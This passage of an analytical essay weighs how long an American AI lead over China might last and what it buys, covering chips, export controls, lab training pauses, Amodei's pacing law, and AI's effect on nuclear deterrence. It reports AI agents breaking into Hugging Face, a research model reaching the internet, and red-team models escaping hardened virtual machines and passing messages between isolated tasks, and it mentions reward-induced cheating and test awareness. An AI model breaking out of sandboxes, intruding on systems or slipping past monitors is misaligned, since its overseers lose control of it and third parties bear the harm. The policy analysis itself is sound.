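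China has enough chips for a run of that size. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. A shortage of chips therefore wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from training one model as large as most of the 2026 Claudes, but it would limit the work before and after that run. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward.

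If most of the American lead consists of algorithms, one departing researcher could take much of it with them. Companies have responded by becoming more secretive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions are a sensible way to protect a lead, but they also make it harder for the public to find out how the company is using it.

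### What lengthens a lead

Export controls seem to be holding back Chinese chipmaking. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and only about 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. AI chips need fast memory called HBM, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, making the gap about a hundredfold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

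More gets past the controls on finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's AI computing power. One sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

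Exports approved by Washington could give China much more AI computing power than smuggling has. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Since an H200 computes about as fast as an H100, that would be more than four times Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025.

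Until recently, Chinese developers could also rent American chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, operators have needed a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), unnamed sources say the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. It is too early to know whether that will happen.

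A shortage of electricity in America may favor China. *US vs China* notes that America's power supply limits how quickly it can add computing capacity, and that China doesn't have the same problem. If China gets enough chips, it may be able to plug them in faster than America can.

Self-improvement could lengthen a lead more than any export rule could. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and its AI researchers let it work twice as fast as its rival. In the next six months it makes a year's progress at the rival's pace, so it ends up twelve months ahead. The leaders seem to be speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. Its in-house models gained 10.5 points on the company's index between August and November 2026, as much as its released Sonnet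 models gained in the eight months to February 2025.

Pretraining loss, a common measure of progress, shows how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. METR found that since the start of 2026 OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast as in 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. But the models' measured capabilities hadn't accelerated nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why.

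A faster pace also changes how much a lead helps safety. Six months now bring twice as much progress as they used to, so the leader may be much further ahead in capability. But its safety researchers have twice as much new behaviour to understand in that time.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down twice in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the first slowdown to the break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents and to preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

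Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped running frontier models in any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published the post, and so were many smaller jobs that didn't yet meet the new security standard. Safety and alignment jobs were to resume first.

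OpenAI used the time to build a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to stop the job unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. This demand is ongoing, and in a race it may matter more than two weeks of lost training.

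The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without any live connection, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how these models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI used the delay well by finding these holes before the model in training did.

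During the second pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. The paper calls full safety cases, like those for aircraft and reactors, an "aspirational north star".

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in all. Both followed incidents, so neither shows that a company would give up its lead because of a danger that hadn't yet appeared. After the August announcements, a researcher who posts under the name Roon hoped that the companies would act "proactively" next time, according to Fortune (2026). The magazine also reported that Anthropic, too, had paused some training.

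OpenAI paused in August without a clear lead, which weakens one part of the argument for a lead, the claim that only a developer who is ahead can slow down. On Anthropic's index, the best OpenAI model released by November was three points behind Fable 5.2, though the two companies' models ran under different settings. OpenAI slowed down because its own models had broken into another company, and perhaps because another break-in would have delayed it by more than two weeks.

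The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that when OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic said it didn't need one. Within four months, Anthropic had delayed its next model.

### Anthropic's delay and the waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 Anthropic staff were moving to safety work. The company had made its stock market debut less than two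 weeks earlier, so it was also asking new shareholders to wait for the next model.

This is the closest example so far of what supporters of a lead promised. A company at or near the front held back before anything went wrong and used the time to work on safety. Protecting the model weights also helps preserve the lead.

The essay proposes that Congress make such precautions compulsory, through a law with five elements:

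1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, as Anthropic has already agreed to do.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one.
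5. **Pacing.** The government could stop a company from training or using a model whose capabilities had outrun its safeguards.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The aim is to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, with no human intervention or understanding. Companies already use AI for many small research tasks, and he doesn't want to ban those. In the meantime, Anthropic will try a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

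Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, finds that the delay may have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Its model gives these median delays:

| Measure | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated |
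|---|---|---|
| **60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027** | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |
| **14-day wait, for every new model** | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one pretraining run while the rest of its research continues. That research can improve models without better pretraining. In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but reinforcement learning and other later work raised their scores on Anthropic's index from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining.

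Kaplan draws a different lesson from these figures. He thinks limiting pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Four recent Claude models went through their later training together, and the ones with stronger pretraining did better on an automated test for misaligned behaviour. Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 and the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, where lower is better. He considers this preliminary, since Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of knowing it was being tested. If he is right, delaying pretraining may do little for safety unless the company also uses the time to fix its reinforcement learning.

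Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost laughable. Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, Amodei is offering to slow down to 85, but the driver needs to stop. Lifland is less critical and thinks even a short wait is useful practice.

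### What a six-month lead can pay for

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a rival, and both normally take the same time to develop each generation of AI. If the leader adds a two-month safety delay to every generation and the rival adds none, the rival catches up after three generations. With a three-month delay, it catches up after two. Any further delay puts the rival ahead.

The rival's own pace may change too. A shortage of chips might add a month to each of its generations, while copying from the leader might save it a month. The lead in months then runs down like this:

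| Leader's delay per generation | Rival | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Normal pace | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 months | Normal pace | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 months | Loses a month to chip shortages | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 months | Saves a month by copying | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 months | Saves a month by copying | 2 | −2 | −6 |

Good security and export controls can be worth as much to a careful leader as extra speed. If losing access to foreign data centres really did add six months to every Chinese developer's work on each model generation, an American company could delay each of its own generations by six months and stay just as far ahead. A delay of 14 days per generation would use up a six-month lead only after 13 generations, so Anthropic is giving up very little in its contest with China.

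Competition among American companies is much tighter. A company that is three months ahead of a rival loses its whole lead if it delays by three months. This is the best reason for Amodei to want a law that applies to all of them, since the national lead is large enough to allow delays that would erase any single company's lead.

Real delays also set a company back less than the example suggests. Amodei's waiting period wouldn't stop a company from selling its new model or from doing research with older ones. Research would run on models two or three months behind the newest, but that lag wouldn't grow with each generation. A six-month lead would cover the delay of about two months that Lifland estimates before AI research is fully automated, and would just about cover the later delay of up to five months.

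The United States could probably do what Amodei proposes without falling behind, if its lead is as long as he thinks. It is harder to say whether that would be enough for safety. Amodei thinks that with the right choices companies can make the risks "very small", and that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown would be needed, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. If Lifland is right, no lead the United States is likely to have would be long enough, and safety would depend on an agreement with China. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's reply to worries about China is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That reply supports a delay of months, but not the many years Lifland thinks are needed.

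The lead needed for pauses also depends on how many model generations are left. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that there will be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Two-month pauses before each would add up to a year, the longest lead in Amodei's range, and three-month pauses would add up to a year and a half.

### Whether the time makes the models safer

A delay helps only if the developer learns enough during it to make the next model safer. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence for its claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of alignment training or safeguards.

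METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a rise in risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

A model that is safe mainly because it can't do much harm becomes less safe with every improvement, which is a serious problem for the claim that a leader uses its lead for safety. Fable 5, from June, scored 169.9 on Anthropic's index, and the best in-house model in November scored 186.3, so the limits that reassured METR in July may already be gone. Amodei's explanation of the six-week delay adds to this concern, since he says Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next models than it had at the time.

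Anthropic let METR publish these criticisms and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. The last of these is the most relevant to the case for a lead. If a company says it stays ahead in order to make AI safe, the share of its computing power that goes to safety research would help outsiders judge that claim, as would knowing whether the share rises when the company gets further ahead.

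The Center for AI Safety thinks Anthropic has failed this kind of test. On 18 November it organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". As The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also noted that in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. The signatories included Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as some people who want AI to advance faster. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed.

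Amodei responds to this charge in his essay, published 12 days after the statement. He says Anthropic is trying to start a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on the rest. He denies that it is rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

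Amodei also admits that although a company has more influence over its competitors when it is in front, getting in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. Spreading those practices is not worth a faster race if even the best of them are, in his words, "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that the approach also works to some extent for a company in second place. If so, Anthropic could give up more than six weeks of its lead and still have some influence over its competitors.

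## Whether AI superiority strengthens or weakens military deterrence

A country could keep its lead in AI, use the extra time well and still be little safer from its enemies. Aschenbrenner, however, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He accepts that the United States could fall behind in other technologies, such as hypersonic missiles or stealth, without upsetting the military balance.

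In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the outcome of the AGI race depends mainly on nuclear weapons. The winner won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, because its rivals could still destroy it, and if AGI undermines nuclear deterrence, everyone is in grave danger, including the winner. Most conflicts stay well below the nuclear level, though, and AI might help a defender a good deal in those.

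### The defence of Taiwan

AI could strengthen deterrence by denial if it made attacks more likely to fail. American planners think about this mostly in connection with Taiwan. A Chinese invasion fleet would have to cross about 130 kilometres of open water at the strait's narrowest point. AI could search satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals for the ships, then match each ship with a weapon in range. It could also steer a drone to its target after jamming had cut the drone off from its operator.

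In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the region, told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape". He hoped drones would delay an invasion for a month while the rest of his forces arrived. This is denial as Mearsheimer describes it, because the attacker would face a long war of attrition instead of a quick victory.

If both sides had equally good AI, Taiwan would probably be easier to defend. China could use AI to find Taiwan's missile launchers and to send its own drones ahead of an invasion fleet. But better sensors most endanger forces that have to move in the open, and the defenders can stay hidden in towns and mountains until the ships sail.

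A lead in AI models may add less to deterrence than one might expect. Suppose the defenders have 2,000 drones and 5 per cent of them hit a ship. Better AI that doubled the hit rate would produce 100 more hits, but so would another 2,000 drones. China makes most of the world's commercial drones, so it could make up for worse software with more drones. Decoys can also draw well-guided weapons away from real targets. Russia and Ukraine both use dummies that copy the look, heat and radar signature of real equipment so that the enemy wastes ammunition on them, according to the Modern War Institute essay.

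### Targeting in the Iran war

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-assisted targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. The cause is disputed. American officials quoted in the press blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had not yet released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played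 in the strike, The Next Web reported in June.

Faster targeting can do harm even if the software makes no mistakes. If a database wrongly lists a school as a military building, a faster system turns that error into an attack sooner. Spending an hour checking each of 1,000 targets would keep about 42 people busy for 24 hours. A large military has enough people for that, so fast targeting doesn't have to be careless. But checking becomes the slowest step, which makes it tempting to cut.

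The war provides less evidence about deterring China. Iran is much weaker than China and has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with after a successful attack.

### Decisions at machine speed

Armed forces want AI partly so that they can act before an opponent has time to respond. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a government in a crisis between nuclear powers might fear losing a conventional war so quickly that it would have no time to make a considered decision about its nuclear weapons. It could respond by adopting launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, or by letting local commanders decide when to fire. Both measures give some protection against surprise but reduce safety.

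People under time pressure tend to trust machines too much, a habit known as automation bias. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the system had malfunctioned. A future officer in his position might trust the computer more. An AI warning system would also have to learn from simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones.

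The same article gives reasons to doubt that governments would be so reckless. Leaders want to control escalation, and armed forces test their equipment and want it to work. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

A state is likely to accept more risk if it is less confident that its second-strike forces would survive an attack. If it expects to lose them within minutes, it has a reason to automate its response instead of waiting to check an alarm. American superiority in AI could therefore lead China to adopt a more dangerous posture if it made China less confident in its forces, even if the United States never intended to attack.

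Conventional weapons could also start a nuclear crisis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons might attack sites connected with a country's nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response. It cites an Indian attack of this kind during the 2025 war with Pakistan.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

In a November 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made the case that second-strike forces would survive. They said an attacker could defeat such forces by destroying them all at once in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", cutting the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shooting down whatever the victim launched.

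Submarines are the hardest targets in a first strike. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Low-frequency sound travels a long way underwater, but the sea distorts it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither crew has heard the other.

AI might help find submarines by combining many faint clues. Sonar could pick up a trace of noise, magnetic sensors might detect a steel hull, and satellite radar might spot the slight wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also discusses satellites carrying lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light. Pimpale says some lidar frequencies can find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have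 to follow each submarine, because the satellites would see it only occasionally.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that this would work well enough. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most current drones can't stay out for long. Some sensors would have to sit in waters where an enemy could sabotage them. The enemy could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where their own navies can protect them.

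The United States has had a temporary advantage against submarines before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, it could never have destroyed all of them at once. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

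AI has a better chance of finding the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese nuclear missiles. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China displays its launchers in parades, so there are plenty of pictures for training a model. AI would only have to narrow each truck's location to an area small enough to bombard.

The defences against this can be very simple. Crews can hide the trucks in tunnels or under netting, move them at night or in cloudy weather, and build dummies. A country doesn't need the best AI to do any of this, and a country with good AI can use it to hide as well as to search. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that AI could add fake objects to an enemy's satellite images and that underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine.

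An attacker also has to get nearly everything right at once. If it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. It can test its sensors on its own submarines and trucks, but it can't rehearse the whole attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's output if it gave the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty.

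### Missile defence and other superweapons

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. It is the most familiar of the superweapons that worry Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect a missile flying at 20 times the speed of sound, work out where it is going and hit it. The United States is considering a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. According to Winter-Levy, it might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal as large as Russia's.

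Suppose a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of a rival's 300 warheads, leaving 15, and each interceptor had an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the misses were independent, the chance of stopping all 15 would depend on the number of interceptors like this:

| Interceptors per warhead | Total for 15 warheads | Chance of stopping all 15 | Total if each warhead travels with ten decoys |
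|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 4% | 165 |
| 2 | 30 | 54% | 330 |
| 3 | 45 | 89% | 495 |

Decoys matter because they cost much less than interceptors. AI might get better at telling decoys from real warheads, but it would need reliable data on how an enemy's decoys behave, and the enemy can hide that data or falsify it during tests.

Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could change these costs by the mid-2030s. Much of the price of a missile or satellite goes to engineers, managers and paperwork. If AI did that work, a leading country could afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old price for every missile. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million today. If the interceptor cost $100,000, building a shield would make sense.

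That would be a hundredfold drop in cost. Pimpale forecasts a drop of about tenfold for military hardware, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even a tenfold drop looks difficult. At the two launch companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, research and development takes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 or 22. If AI did both for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's. To reach a tenfold drop, the remaining costs, which include welding, assembly and materials, would also have to fall by a factor of three to five. Pimpale expects some savings there too, since much of a component's price covers design and testing.

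The argument also requires the rival's costs to stay the same. A country six to twelve months behind could soon use similar AI to build cheaper missiles and decoys. Pimpale's forecast is therefore more plausible if recursive self-improvement makes the gap much larger.

Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean by itself. A state could also smuggle a small nuclear device into an enemy's territory in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia to attack its airfields.

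AI might invent a weapon that nobody has thought of. This possibility is hard to assess, and the claim that superintelligence would be decisive depends heavily on it. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that, as far as they knew, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that this was little comfort, because a country that made such a breakthrough would keep it secret.

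### Cutting communications

An attacker could try to block the order to fire the missiles instead of attacking the missiles themselves. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. AI would make little difference to attacks on some of them. For example, a bunker 700 metres underground can survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knows where it is.

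Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, and the hardest to assess. An intrusion might disable early warning or delay an order long enough for other weapons to arrive. But nuclear networks are probably among the best protected in the world, and states use several that run on different software. An attacker couldn't test its malware on the real system without risking discovery, and the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear war.

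Retaliation may not need an order from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead, though experts disagree about how it worked.

### How much has to survive

Strategists disagree about whether a first strike would be useful if it destroyed most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Many academics think the number of surviving weapons hardly matters, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's would devastate the United States. American governments have long held a different view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that view is right, AI could give its owner some advantage even without finding every enemy missile.

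The other crux is whether weapons planners will have time to keep up with science. Generous and colleagues argue that planners have relied on science moving slowly enough for them to do so. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Even a modest change to a warhead usually takes a decade. But AI has produced some results much sooner than past progress suggested. At their 1994 to 2016 rate of improvement, researchers would not have matched AlphaFold's accuracy in predicting the shapes of complex proteins until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, a speedup that faster computers alone would not have delivered until about 2045.

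Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect that, in most cases, rivals will have time to respond to a country's lead in AI. A computer can work on protein folding or weather forecasting without building anything, and researchers can check its answers against measurements. Covering the oceans with sensors or filling an orbit with interceptors takes factories and years, and the other side can watch it happen. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about a breakthrough in analysing intelligence that a country already collects. It could arrive as a software update, and the other side might not know that its missiles had become visible.

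If AI improved very quickly, such windows of vulnerability could open faster than anyone could close them. Armed forces would still need time to test a new capability and plan around it, and a leader would still have to decide to risk a nuclear war. Winter-Levy thinks these limits would outlast the technical ones, but doesn't claim to know for how long.

Generous and colleagues think the United States should stop relying on a few kinds of weapon and prepare many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They admit that this could set off an arms race. Other states might take similar precautions, such as building more warheads, driving their launchers faster or letting junior officers launch, which would make accidents more likely. A lead in AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if every second-strike force survived.

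### The American nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or opposing an American plan to put atomic energy under international control, even though the United States had already used the bomb twice. In 1948 the Soviet Union backed a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, although those particular aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had kept the city supplied for almost a year.

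The American nuclear monopoly may have kept the Soviet Union from taking over the rest of Europe. Churchill claimed in 1949 that only the American bomb had prevented this, but his claim is hard to test because the Soviet Union may never have intended to attack.

Winter-Levy thinks American leaders held back during the US nuclear monopoly partly for moral and political reasons. They didn't believe the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. They also had few usable weapons. In the middle of 1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, none of them assembled, and it took 39 men more than two days to put one together.

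An AI lead might be easier to exploit than the US nuclear monopoly of the 1940s, because disabling a rival's computers would kill far fewer people than bombing its cities. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles with small nuclear warheads could disarm a country while killing tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which might weaken the taboo against nuclear attack. Lower death tolls would remove some of the moral restraint that applied in the 1940s, but the attacker would still have to be confident of destroying almost all of its targets.

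### Has nuclear superiority helped in crises?

After 1949 the question became whether having more nuclear weapons than a nuclear-armed rival was useful. The argument for superiority is that the weaker state would suffer more in a nuclear war and so has more reason to back down in a crisis (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

Suppose two sides are quarrelling over something worth 2 units to each, and a war would do 20 units of damage to the stronger side and 100 to the weaker. If each side weighs the expected damage against what it stands to gain, the stronger would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of war and the weaker only 2 per cent, so the weaker should back down first. But if war would do 100 units of damage to both, having more weapons makes no difference. The dispute about superiority is therefore closely related to the dispute about damage limitation.

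Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. The result held after he accounted for conventional military strength and how states get into crises. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he found that the state with the larger arsenal was more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

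Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, reached the opposite conclusion by studying 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded something and threatened force if it didn't get it. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely to get what they demanded than other states. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book, they report that this was true even when the threatening state had nuclear superiority.

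They attribute the result to what nuclear weapons can and can't do. A state can't seize territory or hostages with a nuclear bomb, and using one as punishment would do the state itself so much harm that few opponents believe the threat. Nuclear-armed Britain couldn't make Egypt give way over the Suez Canal in 1956, and the United States couldn't get Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 without a war. Nuclear threats are more believable in self-defence, because a state fighting for survival might use the bomb.

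The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 per cent of the crises in a database often used for such research contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew in American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had threatened the other. Sechser and Fuhrmann also say, in Duck of Minerva's *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, that the superior and inferior sides in Kroenig's 20 crises won about equally often; his result appears only after statistical adjustments.

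Those adjustments have to correct for a lot with few cases. Higgins et al. found in *Survivability Not Superiority* that Kroenig's result didn't hold up under other reasonable ways of classifying the crises and building the model. Ashley and Kim report in *Replication data for: A Test of Resolve* that they still found a link between a larger arsenal and success after correcting some weaknesses in earlier work.

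Sechser and Fuhrmann's evidence also has a weakness. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, point out that states can often avoid a crisis they expect to lose. If the weaker side gives way early, the stronger side's success never enters the data, and the remaining crises are between well-matched opponents. Superiority might then look useless even if it worked. But if superiority did work this way, weaker states should start fewer crises with stronger ones. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* tested this and found that a larger arsenal didn't make nuclear-armed opponents any less likely to start a crisis.

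The evidence gives little reason to expect that superiority will get a state what it wants from a nuclear-armed rival. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a swarm of drones can seize territory, which a nuclear bomb can't, and a government would be more willing to use the drones. AI may therefore be better suited to coercion. This matters most against countries without nuclear weapons. By contrast, Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of nuclear-armed North Korea's but can hardly force it to do anything it strongly opposes.

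### Turning a lead into power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and asks how it would change the balance between the United States and China. It proposes five mechanisms by which either country could gain or lose power:

1. Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity.
2. More influence over the information people around the world receive.
3. New military capabilities.
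4. Large-scale misalignment or loss of control.
5. Political effects that follow from the others.

Only one of the five is directly military. Loss of control would take power away from the country that built the AGI, and the political effects could help or hurt that country. A boom that put millions out of work might leave a country richer but too divided to use its wealth abroad. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion society against such effects, alongside measures to keep American technology out of China.

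CNAS argues that building AGI would not by itself make either country dominant. The AGI would have to perform specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. An AI that finds a flaw in an enemy's software can be useful the same day, but a better submarine designed by AI is useful only after a shipyard has built it. The first Columbia-class submarine will have taken about 11 years to build. At that pace, a rival six to twelve months behind in AI would match the leader's original design tools long before the new submarine went to sea.

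A short lead in AI models is more likely to bring security in tasks that depend mainly on software, such as defending networks or analysing intelligence. In these areas, a rival would also find it hardest to tell how far ahead the leader was, or whether it was preparing to defend itself or attack.

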